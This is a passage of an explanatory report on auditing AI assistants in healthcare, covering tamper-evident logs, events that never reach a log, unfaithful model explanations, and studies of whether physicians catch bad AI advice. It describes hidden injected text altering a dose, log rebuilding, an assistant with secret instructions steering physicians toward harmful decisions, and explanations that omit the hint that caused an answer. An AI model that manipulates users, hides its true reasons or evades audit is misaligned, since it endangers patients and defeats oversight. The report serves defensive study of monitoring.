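| 2 | Model drafted 10 mg (edited to 2.5 mg) | b940 | 51a7 |
| 3 | Dr A signed an order for 10 mg | 2fd8 | e603 |

The third fingerprint changes even though nobody touched the third entry, because it is computed partly from the second fingerprint. Anyone who recomputes the chain will notice that the second entry no longer matches b940. If the employee replaces b940 with 51a7, the second entry matches but the third doesn't. Correcting the third fingerprint moves the mismatch to the fourth entry, and so on through the rest of the log.

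### Rebuilding the whole chain

But the formula is public, so the employee, or anyone else who can write to the whole log, can replace 2fd8 with e603 and recompute everything after it. The rebuilt log then passes every check.

*BioFirewall* (2026), a proposed screening system for AI agents that design genetic material, has this weakness in its current release because the same administrators control the log and the program that verifies it. Adding a secret key to the formula stops someone who can edit the log but doesn't have the key, though not an administrator who has both. Removing entries from the end of a log is even easier, since the first two entries in the table form a valid chain without the third.

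To expose a rebuilt log, the hospital has to deposit the latest fingerprint and the number of entries with someone it doesn't control. Suppose it sends them to a timestamping service every midnight, and the doctor's signature was the last entry on 6 October. The service then holds the fingerprint 2fd8. When the pharmacist queries the dose a week later, the employee rebuilds the log. An investigator recomputes the chain up to that entry and gets e603, so someone must have changed the log after the deposit. The service receives only the fingerprint and the count, not patient data.

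*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested this on a simulated log of 10,000 agent actions. A chain alone revealed edits at nine of the ten places tested. It missed the edit to the last entry because no later entry contained that entry's fingerprint. The test also included ten rival versions of the log, each consistent with itself. The chain alone revealed none of them, while comparison with an outside deposit revealed all ten. These results follow from how hashes work, so the test mainly confirms that the software works as designed.

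They deposited their fingerprints on a public blockchain, a shared database that no single party controls. A hospital rarely needs a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that storage nobody can overwrite is enough for internal audits, and that a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler when both sides agree to trust it. In the EU, a timestamp from an officially qualified provider also creates a legal presumption that the data is intact, according to *Mandato* (2026), a proposal for controlling and logging agents' actions.

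A deposit protects only the entries made before it. With nightly deposits, an intruder who takes over the log server at three in the afternoon can rewrite everything since midnight. More frequent deposits leave less to rewrite. A mismatch also doesn't show what the original entry was, so the hospital needs a copy of the log stored somewhere else to recover it. An entry that was false when the software wrote it still gets a valid fingerprint.

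### Events that never reach the log

In 2025 Zack Korman, a security researcher, told Microsoft that Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office documents and email, could read and summarise a file without a matching entry in the audit log. Microsoft fixed the flaw on 17 August 2025 but reportedly decided not to notify customers, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*. Redmond (2025), in *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records*, describes a narrower problem, in which Copilot's audit records lacked some details of the files it had used. Either way, the log could have omitted the one document that explained an answer. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* points out that customers had no reason to suspect this.

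A hash chain wouldn't have revealed the gap, because the existing entries would all have matched their fingerprints. Numbering the entries doesn't help either if the missing event never got a number.

Logging therefore has to happen where the model can't influence it. In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) have the software around the model record the documents it receives as well as its tool calls, in a store the agent has no permission to change.

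A hospital could also compare the EHR's log of each document it releases with the assistant's log, which should list each document the model received. A document that appears in only one log points to a gap, even if the supplier hasn't disclosed a flaw.

An agent may still reach the data another way. For example, the built-in tools that bypassed Kodathala's checkpoint left no entry in its log. His strongest remedy is to keep all passwords on the checkpoint's computer, so that a tool that bypasses it has none to use.

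A log of tool calls leaves out some important events. When a conversation gets too long for the model's input, the software may replace the older part with a summary, which may omit an instruction such as "check with me before ordering anything". Shah and Kathrotia planted faults in 120 simulated agent runs, including lost instructions, poisoned memories and reused approvals. A log of tool calls was enough to detect 20 of them, while one that also covered summaries, memory and handovers between agents was enough to detect 118. The researchers chose faults of the kinds their broader log was designed to catch, so it would probably do worse on real failures, but a log of tool calls alone would still miss a lot.

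### Patient data in the log

A log that holds the model's full input is as confidential as the patient's chart. If the log uses a hash chain, deleting an old entry for privacy reasons breaks the chain just as tampering would.

One solution is to encrypt the content and store it outside the log. The log entry then holds only metadata, such as the time, the event number and the tool's name, plus a fingerprint of the content. An investigator with permission can decrypt the content, compute its fingerprint and check that it matches the one in the log. *Post-Quantum Authentication Protocol for Internet of Medical Things* (2026), a design for connected medical devices, similarly keeps patients' names and ages out of the chain.

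Separate storage also makes it easier to restrict access. In the system that Bindschaedler and colleagues built, every event has its own encryption key. If an investigator needs three events out of a thousand, the hospital hands over only the keys to those three. However, the software derives the keys for each batch of events from a single batch key, so a court that obtained the batch key could read the whole batch.

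The hospital can also prove that one patient's entry belongs to the deposited log without revealing the other entries. The software pairs up the fingerprints of 100 entries, hashes each pair into a new fingerprint and repeats this until one is left, which goes into the deposit. To link an entry to that final fingerprint, the hospital has to disclose only seven other fingerprints from these steps.

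Microsoft's products already separate content from metadata. Microsoft says Copilot's audit record contains the user, the time, the files Copilot opened, the model version and message identifiers. It says the text of the prompts and responses is in the user's mailbox, and that staff need a special role to view it in the compliance reports. For agents that customers build themselves in Copilot Studio, the audit log includes a conversation identifier but not the text.

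The two parts can also be kept for different lengths of time. Microsoft keeps Copilot's audit records for 180 days by default, while a separate policy determines how long it keeps the text. If a family complains after seven months, a hospital that never changed the default may have the conversation but no audit record of which files Copilot opened.

When the hospital no longer wants to keep the content, it can destroy the encryption key. Nobody can then read the content, but the log entry and its fingerprint remain, so the chain still verifies. Kodathala's software gets the same result by clearing the encrypted content and keeping the row, then adding an entry to record the erasure.

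In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, a hospital achieves nothing by deleting only one event's key, because the software can derive it again from the batch key. The researchers also don't promise that destroying keys satisfies European privacy law, since the remaining metadata may still identify a patient.

Metadata can reveal a lot about a patient. A plain fingerprint of a five-digit patient number does little to hide the number, because anyone can compute the fingerprints of all 100,000 possible numbers and look for a match. Shah and Kathrotia suggest computing fingerprints of such identifiers with a secret key. Even the size of a record can suggest that a patient had a scan or a long clinical note, according to *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025).

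Once the content is gone, the hospital can't search it for a hidden line or run the same request again. The metadata can still be useful. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical health system that introduces a note-drafting assistant and finds several months later that some patients with abnormal results were followed up late. Its investigators need to know which version and settings produced each note, who approved them, and how often clinicians accepted drafts with few edits. A hospital could keep this information for longer than the notes' text.

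### What the model's own explanation is worth

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a log can include this text. An investigator might then read it as the reason for the decision.

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested whether that is safe by giving ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 medical exam questions, each with an added hint that pointed to a wrong option. The models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. They had answered 86% to 92% of the same questions correctly without a hint, so the hint must have caused most of these mistakes. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it about half the time. In the referral case, the model's reasoning might likewise cover the patient's weight and stroke risk but omit the white text that determined the dose.

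Researchers have also removed a stated reason to see whether the answer changes. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) asked six models to name the clinical concepts behind their answers to 150 exam questions. Deleting one of these concepts from the question changed the answer only 23.3% of the time. In a similar test by Afolabi and colleagues, removing one step of a model's reasoning changed the answer about 10% of the time.

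These two figures probably exaggerate the problem, because a concept can be a real reason for an answer even if deleting it leaves the answer unchanged. A doctor who finds three signs of appendicitis would have made the same diagnosis from two, but the third sign was still a reason for it. Correct answers may also have more evidence behind them, which could explain why deleting a concept changed them less often than wrong ones (21.2% against 39.8%). Bolla and colleagues suspect instead that the models reach correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. The experiment with hints is more convincing because the researchers knew what had changed the answer.

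A model can give a medically correct explanation that had no effect on its answer, so checking the explanation for medical errors can't show whether it gives the real reason for the answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) concludes that testing this requires changing the input and seeing how the model responds.

Bolla and colleagues also asked each question ten times, and between 73% and 96% of a model's runs gave the same answer, depending on the model. Rewording the question without changing its meaning changed about 10% of answers from the most consistent model and about half from the least consistent. So if the hospital reruns the referral request once and gets 2.5 milligrams, the log may still be accurate in showing that the original draft said 10 milligrams.

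Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of their log, partly because its form varies between models and it may contain private information. A hospital has more to gain from keeping it. If the reasoning mentions an instruction in the letter, the investigator knows where to look first, but if it doesn't, the letter may still be the cause. The UK AI Security Institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, so investigators may have to rely more on such experiments in future.

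### What it costs, and who reads it

Making a log tamper-evident takes little extra time or storage. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests, a typical tamper-evident entry took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. Shah and Kathrotia measured 12.5 to 81.6 microseconds, depending on the type of event, and an average of 524 bytes. Nobody would notice the delay, because a call to a language model usually takes seconds.

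A hospital whose assistant handles 10,000 requests a day, with ten logged events per request, would produce 100,000 log entries a day. These would take up about 51 megabytes a day, or 19 gigabytes a year, and writing them would take less than five seconds of computing time a day. The full text of the requests would take up about a gigabyte a day, 20 times as much as the log entries. If the hospital deposited a fingerprint on a low-cost blockchain after every 100 entries, it would pay about $2.30 a day at the prices that Bindschaedler and colleagues assumed.

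Agents that work by looking at a screen take much more storage to log. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that the screenshots from a thousand steps take up hundreds of megabytes or more, compared with half a megabyte for the log entries.

Staff time is likely to cost more than storage. A deposited fingerprint exposes tampering only if someone recomputes the chain and compares the result with the fingerprint. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest letting outsiders claim money when they prove fraud, because otherwise nobody may bother to check. Microsoft advises customers to review their Copilot reports routinely.

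A well-organised log makes this work easier. In one of Bindschaedler and colleagues' simulated incidents, a text search for a safety check returned 79 entries, of which one was relevant. A search by named fields returned only that entry. Software could also prepare a daily list of refused tool calls, or of letters whose extracted text doesn't match the visible page, but staff would still have to act on it.

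In the referral case, the hidden line was in the log before the doctor opened the draft, but nobody looked at the log until the pharmacist queried the dose.

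## Do professionals notice when an assistant is wrong?

In the referral case, the doctor had the draft open for 45 seconds, corrected a misspelt name and signed the wrong dose. A hospital that relies on that signature assumes that a qualified person will usually catch bad advice. When researchers tested this assumption by giving professionals advice with known errors, the professionals' decisions got much worse, even among specialists and physicians who had taken a course on AI. But clinicians with a good assistant tend to do better than clinicians without one.

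### Mistakes planted in the advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians practising in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's output, so they should have been better prepared than most. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using their normal reference sources and, if they wanted, suggestions from GPT-4o. Half the physicians got the model's suggestions unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

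*When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one case in which a 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that got worse during the day. Her blood test pointed to myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease that disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The altered suggestion was ALS, a fatal nerve disease. It cited a test of muscle activity that the physicians had never received, so they could have caught the error by checking the suggestion against the case.

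Three other physicians, who didn't know which group each answer came from, scored the participants' reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered suggestions and 73.3% with flawed ones. The first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with unaltered suggestions and 76.1% with flawed ones.

These averages understate the effect of the errors because half of the second group's cases came with good advice. If the groups did equally well on those cases, the errors lowered first-choice accuracy by about 29 percentage points on the other half. Also, only about 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

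The trial was small, and since every physician had taken the course, it can't show how much the course helped. It also had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. Bihorac reports that Jabbour and colleagues (2023) made that comparison in a larger American study, which gave 457 clinicians cases of acute respiratory failure. When the clinicians saw predictions from a systematically biased model, their accuracy was 11.3 points lower than when they worked unaided. Showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used recovered little of the loss.

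Doctors may not check advice more carefully when they believe it comes from a machine. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomised study in which doctors who teach internal medicine in hospitals adopted recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed the source was AI or a human specialist.

### An assistant with a hidden aim

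Those studies used errors chosen in advance. A conversational assistant can also respond to the doctor's doubts, which makes it more dangerous if someone has set it up to mislead.

Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, tested this on 225 physicians from 42 countries. The cases came from neurocritical care, the treatment of life-threatening brain conditions, in which all the participants had expertise. Each physician used the same model under two sets of secret instructions. One set told it to steer the physician towards correct options and the other towards harmful ones, as defined by a consensus of experts. The researchers analysed 2,485 decisions:

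| | Steered towards correct options | Steered towards harmful options |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 | 190 |

Experience did not clearly protect physicians. Of the 190 physicians who made harmful decisions with the misleading assistant, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians said they suspected systematic steering or manipulation.

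Both versions of the assistant steered the physicians, so the 47-point gap doesn't measure how far the harmful version moved them from what they would have decided alone. Unaided physicians would probably make harmful decisions more than 2% of the time, but it is hard to believe that specialists in the field would do so half the time.

The experiment also did not measure how often assistants in real use have such instructions. The instructions would have to reach the assistant, for example through a tampered system prompt or a manipulated note like the one that Doctronic's software copied into later chats. The physicians were deciding about anonymised cases, and some might have been more cautious with a patient in front of them.

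Although almost none of the 190 physicians guessed the cause, 49 reported something unusual. This result is more hopeful, because a hospital where many doctors use the same assistant might need only a few such reports to start an investigation, provided that busy doctors take the time to make them.

Lay people did not reliably recognise hidden steering either. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 participants rated their options in everyday situations, such as buying a fitness tracker or dealing with a fight with a close friend. They then consulted an AI adviser and rated the options again. One group had a neutral adviser, a second had an adviser with a hidden objective to promote one of the worse options, and a third had an adviser with the same objective plus established influence tactics.

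PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, published the experiment in September 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) gives the final figures, in which the misaligned advisers shifted preferences towards the worse options by up to 38 percentage points in the financial situations and 20 in the emotional ones. Adding the tactics didn't reliably increase the effect.

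Most people were still satisfied with the advice. In the financial situations, 86.8% of those with the plain misaligned adviser called it helpful, compared with 78.9% of those whose misaligned adviser also used tactics and 97.5% of those with the neutral adviser. Without being asked, 13.2% of the plain misaligned group and 28.9% of the tactics group mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. The tactics may therefore have made the adviser easier to suspect without making it more effective, but each group had only about 40 people, so that difference could be due to chance.

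The choices were hypothetical, and the advisers had the participants' personality profiles, which a hospital's assistant would not normally have for its doctors. Nonalgorithmic raises the question of what a health system learns when its clinicians say in a survey that they are satisfied with a model. On this evidence, the health system learns very little about whether the model's advice is good.

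### Learning from what happens to patients

A doctor who accepts bad advice may still notice the mistake when the patient fails to improve. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians use this evidence. They recruited physicians online and asked them to treat an invented disease with an invented drug. Each physician saw 60 patients, one at a time. A label, supposedly from an AI, marked half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

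The patients' labels had no effect on recovery in either experiment. In the first, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

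| | Drug works (105 physicians) | Drug is useless (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the drug to "highly sensitive" patients | 89% | 78% |
| Gave the drug to "less sensitive" patients | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

The physicians' own choices may have helped to mislead them in the first experiment. They gave the drug to about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, so about 19 of those 30 would have recovered. They gave it to only about 17 of the 30 others, so about 14 of that group would have recovered. A physician who compared only the recoveries would conclude that the labels were right, although the difference came entirely from how many patients in each group got the drug.

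This can't be the whole explanation. In the second experiment the drug made no difference to recovery, so both groups recovered equally often. The physicians still rated the drug about 20 points higher for the "highly sensitive" patients. They also believed that the drug worked. Many patients recovered after taking it, and the physicians apparently gave too little weight to those who recovered without it.

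In the first experiment, the researchers also asked participants how reliable the AI seemed and how they felt about AI in general. Neither answer predicted how often they gave the drug. A hospital therefore can't assume that its more sceptical doctors are more likely to catch a bad classification.

Vinas and colleagues warn against applying these results directly to clinics. Their physicians had no charts or medical histories and no information on whether anyone had validated the AI, so it was reasonable to trust the labels at first. In other ways the task was easier than real practice, because the physicians made the same simple choice 60 times in a row and saw each outcome immediately. A real doctor may wait weeks to learn an outcome, or never learn it, and sees many other kinds of patient between similar cases.

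### Trials in which AI helped

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 US physicians written cases and a version of GPT-4 customised for joint work. The physician and the model each analysed the case. The model then listed where they agreed and disagreed, criticised each possible diagnosis and invited discussion. One group saw the model's analysis first, while the other gave their own answers first, using conventional resources, and could revise them afterwards.

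The physicians scored 75% with conventional resources alone, 82% when the AI gave a second opinion and 85% when it gave the first. The gains seem to have come partly from how the physicians and the model worked together. An earlier trial with the same cases found no significant improvement when physicians had ordinary access to a model, even though the model alone outscored the physicians using it.

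However, the higher scores don't show that the physicians could supervise the AI. The model alone averaged 87%, slightly but not significantly above both groups of physicians who used it. A physician who copied all of its answers would also have scored 87%, well above the 75% for physicians working without it, but would have caught none of its mistakes. Researchers have to look at cases where the advice is wrong to find out whether people catch errors.

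Everett and colleagues reported that when the AI gave a second opinion, scores for final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases and rose in 36%. Nearly all the physicians (96% in one group and 97% in the other) said the recommendations made them more confident in their list of diagnoses.

The strongest field evidence comes from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Kenya. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during the visit and alerts the clinician if a diagnosis or treatment seems to conflict with national guidelines. The clinician decides how to respond. Michigan Public (2026) quotes a user named Njeri, who says that without the tool she would have sent home a child who may need surgery and whose condition a specialist then confirmed.

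*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of the tool, covered 39,849 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer in every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a later randomised trial, included 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, who treat patients but aren't physicians. According to epocrates, reviewers who didn't know which officers had the tool found that it led to more complete notes, more appropriate diagnoses and sounder treatment plans. Experts judged more than 90% of 1,000 high-severity alerts safe and appropriate, and the researchers linked no serious adverse event to the tool.

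But the patients didn't do measurably better. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. There were only about 200 failures in the whole trial, so a modest benefit or harm could have gone undetected. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover even if their treatment plan could have been better, so it is hard for any tool to improve this measure.

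### Why the results differ

Whether physicians benefit from deferring to an assistant depends mostly on the quality of its advice. If it is usually right, they will gain on average, but deferring still hurts them when it is wrong.

Xu, Duhaime and colleagues measured both effects in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025; final version in Nature Medicine, August 2026), using an AI that diagnosed skin conditions and explained its reasoning. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a language model's explanations raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. If those are percentage points, lay people gain overall only if the AI is right more than about 62% of the time. Most commercial assistants would presumably exceed that rate on common conditions, but their users would still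 be worse off whenever the assistant was wrong.

The primary care physicians in the same study did much better. Their accuracy held steady even when a wrong answer came with a convincing explanation, while medical students deferred more. This is the best evidence for the assumption that a qualified person will catch bad advice, but it seems to contradict Barrit and colleagues, who found no clear protection from experience. The tasks may explain the difference. A physician can compare an explanation of a rash with a photograph of it. In Barrit's experiment, the assistant worked towards a harmful decision over a whole conversation, and there may have been no single claim that a quick look at the case would disprove. Nobody has directly tested whether the tasks explain the difference.

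The order of judgement also matters, but the evidence is mixed. Columbia DBMI reports that even Xu's physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own. Yet Everett's physicians scored 8.9 points higher on final diagnosis and next steps when the AI answered first.

Both results make sense if seeing the AI's answer first mainly makes people more likely to adopt it. Everett's model was better than the physicians at these cases, so adopting its answers raised their scores. Seeing the AI's answer first would probably have lowered their scores if the assistant had often been wrong or an attacker had manipulated it. A hospital that chooses the order by average score will tend to show the AI's answer first, which makes its doctors more likely to adopt the assistant's wrong answers when it fails.

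Letting the doctor go first has a different problem, which is that the second opinion can partly repeat the first, as it did in the experiments by Lopez and colleagues. In a sample of 58 of Everett's cases, the model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it was given them, and in 3% when it wasn't.

Making a judgement before seeing the AI's answer doesn't always help people catch its errors, either. Bihorac describes an experiment in which 48 physicians listened to recorded heart sounds while an AI became less and less reliable. Writing down their own judgement first didn't improve the physicians' overall accuracy.

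In Penda's clinics the clinician writes the plan and the software checks it, which is the reverse of the referral case. If AI Consult misses a problem, the clinician still has their own plan. If it raises a wrong alert, the clinician can compare it with the assessment they have already made. This arrangement is probably safer when the assistant is wrong, but the Kenyan trial can't confirm that because nobody planted errors in the alerts, which would be hard to justify with real patients.

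Most of the evidence about missed errors therefore comes from simulations, which can understate or overstate how well people catch errors in real work. The participants know they are in a study, no patient will suffer, and no pharmacist or nurse is there to query a bad order. Qazi's physicians met an error in half of their cases, and people may become less watchful when errors are rarer. Simulations also give people much more time. Everett's physicians spent ten to twelve minutes on a case and Qazi's had twelve and a half, while the doctor in the referral case spent 45 seconds on the draft. These experiments may therefore make human review look better than it is in a busy clinic.

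### What it costs to disagree

A doctor who suspects the AI is wrong still has to decide whether to overrule it, and the law may discourage doing so. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports on mock-juror experiments led by Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University.

More than 1,300 members of the public read about a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan and was being sued. In one case the scan showed bleeding in the brain. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) and Bettelheim give the share who sided with the patient:

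| What the jurors read about AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleeding | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often it misses abnormalities | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleeding and the radiologist disagreed | 73% |

In a second case, about a missed lung cancer, 78.7% of jurors sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer. Telling jurors the AI's error rate also helped radiologists who had disagreed with it. Bernstein suspects that without this information, jurors think of AI as magic that never fails.

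These were invented cases, and Bettelheim notes that real courts have set few precedents. In all of them the radiologist turned out to be wrong, which a radiologist can't know while reading a scan. Suppose the AI flags a scan and the radiologist, after looking carefully, thinks there is a 2% chance of bleeding. If the radiologist dismisses the flag in 50 such cases, one patient on average will have a missed bleed, and that patient's lawyer can point to the AI's warning. If the radiologist orders another scan each time, 49 patients will have a scan they didn't need, but they are unlikely to sue. Bernstein worries about this kind of defensive medicine, which raises costs and makes patients anxious.

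Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently held physicians more liable than the AI's seller, the health system or regulators. In November 2026 the AMA called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients.

An audit trail may strengthen the pressure to agree with the AI. It records each override with the doctor's name and the time, so a patient's lawyer can find an override that might otherwise have stayed unknown. The log also includes acceptances, but each one looks like thousands of others, and the mock trials suggest that jurors are more forgiving of a doctor when the AI made the same mistake. A doctor who is only slightly surer of their own judgement than of the AI's therefore has a personal reason to accept its recommendation.

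Suppose the doctor in the referral case had noticed the 10 milligrams and changed it to 2.5. The log would show that the AI recommended one dose and the doctor ordered a quarter of it. That would have been the right decision, but the patient could still have a stroke, because anticoagulants only reduce the risk. Her family's lawyer would find the override in the log, and the doctor would have to explain it to people who may assume the computer was right. The mock trials didn't cover a correct override followed by a bad outcome, so it is unclear how jurors would react.

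This also makes the log harder to interpret. An unchanged draft could mean that the doctor checked it and agreed, didn't read it, or had doubts but decided that disagreeing wasn't worth the risk. A hospital that sees few overrides can't conclude that the advice is good or that its doctors are checking it.

More detail in the record could protect the doctor instead. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a second experiment by Bernstein's group, published in March 2026, in which 282 mock jurors read the brain bleed case. The AI flagged the scan and the radiologist wrongly saw no bleeding. Nearly 75% of jurors found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after.

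The patient suffered the same harm in both versions, but the versions differed in the evidence that the radiologist had made an independent judgement. A log entry provides that evidence if it includes the doctor's own earlier reading, but not if it shows only "alert dismissed". Bettelheim questions whether doctors can find the time for a second reading.

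## How can human review be made to do real work?

The number of harmful outputs that get past a hospital's reviewers is the product of three quantities:

`harmful outputs that take effect = cases × share with a harmful output × share of those that reviewers miss`

Suppose a hospital's assistant writes 20,000 drafts in a month. In 2% of them, something would harm the patient if a doctor signed the draft unchanged, and reviewers miss 40% of these. The assistant then produces 400 harmful drafts, the reviewers stop 240, and 160 take effect. The figures are invented, but 2% is a little below the rate of severe harm that Wu and colleagues measured for the best system in their test. Changing the two shares gives:

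| | Harmful drafts | Share missed | Take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 40% | 160 |
| No review | 2% | 100% | 400 |
| Better reviewers | 2% | 20% | 80 |
| Better assistant | 1% | 40% | 80 |
| Much better assistant, less watchful reviewers | 0.5% | 80% | 80 |

In the last row, only 40 harmful drafts would have taken effect if the reviewers had stayed as watchful as before.

The hospital knows how many drafts it gets, but it doesn't know either share. Agreement rates don't help, because a doctor who signs everything unread makes the right decision on 98% of these drafts but misses every harmful one.

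### Review in name only

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a large US health insurer, had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software checked whether the diagnosis on each claim was one for which Cigna would pay for the treatment. It sent the mismatches to a doctor, who could sign off the refusals in batches.

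Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said the software was a simple sorting tool, not AI, that it helped doctors get paid faster, and that no patient was denied care because the reviews came after treatment. But a refusal after treatment can still leave a patient with a bill. At 1.2 seconds each, all 300,000 refusals would have taken about 100 hours of doctors' time. Nobody can read a patient's file that fast, so whether or not the refusals were correct, the doctor's signature added almost nothing to the software's decision.

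The timestamps in an audit trail can expose this kind of review. A 300-word draft takes over a minute to read at normal speed, so the doctor who signed the apixaban order after 45 seconds probably didn't read all of it.

### Lowering the share missed

Researchers have tested the common proposal that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Physicians deferred less to the AI in one experiment, but their accuracy didn't improve in another. Recording a judgement first also takes up much of the time that a draft saves. A hospital could limit this step to the decisions that matter most, for example by having the doctor type in the anticoagulant dose before the draft opens. In the referral case, the software could then have compared the doctor's dose with the one in the draft.

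Planting known errors in drafts is a way to measure how often reviewers miss mistakes. The software occasionally inserts a wrong dose, records whether the reviewer catches it, and removes the error before it reaches the patient. Airports test baggage screeners the same way, by adding pictures of weapons to X-rays of real bags. If reviewers miss 40 of 100 planted errors, their miss rate for such errors is about 40%, give or take 10 points.

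The hospital can then estimate how many real errors it never noticed. If reviewers catch 60% of planted errors and corrected 240 harmful drafts in a month, there were about 400 harmful drafts and 160 got through. The estimate is accurate only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Experiments on physicians have used planted errors for years, but using them as a routine check on AI drafts is still mostly a recommendation.

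The other proposals also rest more on reasoning than on trials with AI drafts. Reviewers need the underlying source, including any extracted text that doesn't show on the page. But access alone isn't enough. Qazi's physicians had the full written cases and still did worse when the advice was wrong.

Matching review to risk can catch more harmful drafts in the same amount of time. At 45 seconds each, reviewing 20,000 drafts takes 250 hours a month. Suppose 2,000 of them contain orders for dangerous drugs and account for half of the 400 harmful drafts. In the same 250 hours, reviewers could give each of those 2,000 three minutes and each of the rest 30 seconds. If they then missed 15% of the harmful drafts in the first group and 45% in the second, 120 harmful drafts would take effect instead of 160, and fewer of those would involve the dangerous drugs. This approach fails if the hospital sorts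 the drafts badly, or if an attacker can make a dangerous draft look routine.

A second reader who also missed 40% would cut the 160 to 64 if the two readers' mistakes were unrelated, but they usually aren't. Both readers may be looking at the same incomplete summary, and the second may check less carefully after seeing the first one's signature. Double reading has a good record in European breast screening programmes, which have long had two radiologists read each mammogram, but it is too expensive for every discharge letter.

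Finally, a reviewer has to be able to reject a draft. A hospital makes accepting drafts easier than rejecting them if it requires a written reason only for rejections, or sets a quota that leaves no time to reject anything.

### Utah's plan for reducing review

Utah's pilot with Doctronic is unusual because the state wrote down in advance how much review the AI would get and when most of it would stop. The rules are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "Draft" in its title.

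A patient who wants a renewal proves their identity and uploads a photo of the bottle or label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national prescription database, and asks about side effects, other drugs and recent illness. It then either approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician. Review of the approvals has three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
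2. For the next 1,000 patients, a physician reviews every renewal afterwards.
3. After that, the AI renews prescriptions by itself and physicians review 5% to 10% of them each month.

In every phase, the AI must pass a case to a physician if it is complicated or the information conflicts. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026) and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) both report that the first limit, 250, applies to each group of medicines. The agreement doesn't mention groups. If the limit were 250 patients in total, the roughly 190 drugs on the list would average only one or two patients each, and some would probably have none.

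The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark. Utah was stricter with Legion Health, another company whose AI renews prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with Legion's AI in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000.

### What the 97% counts

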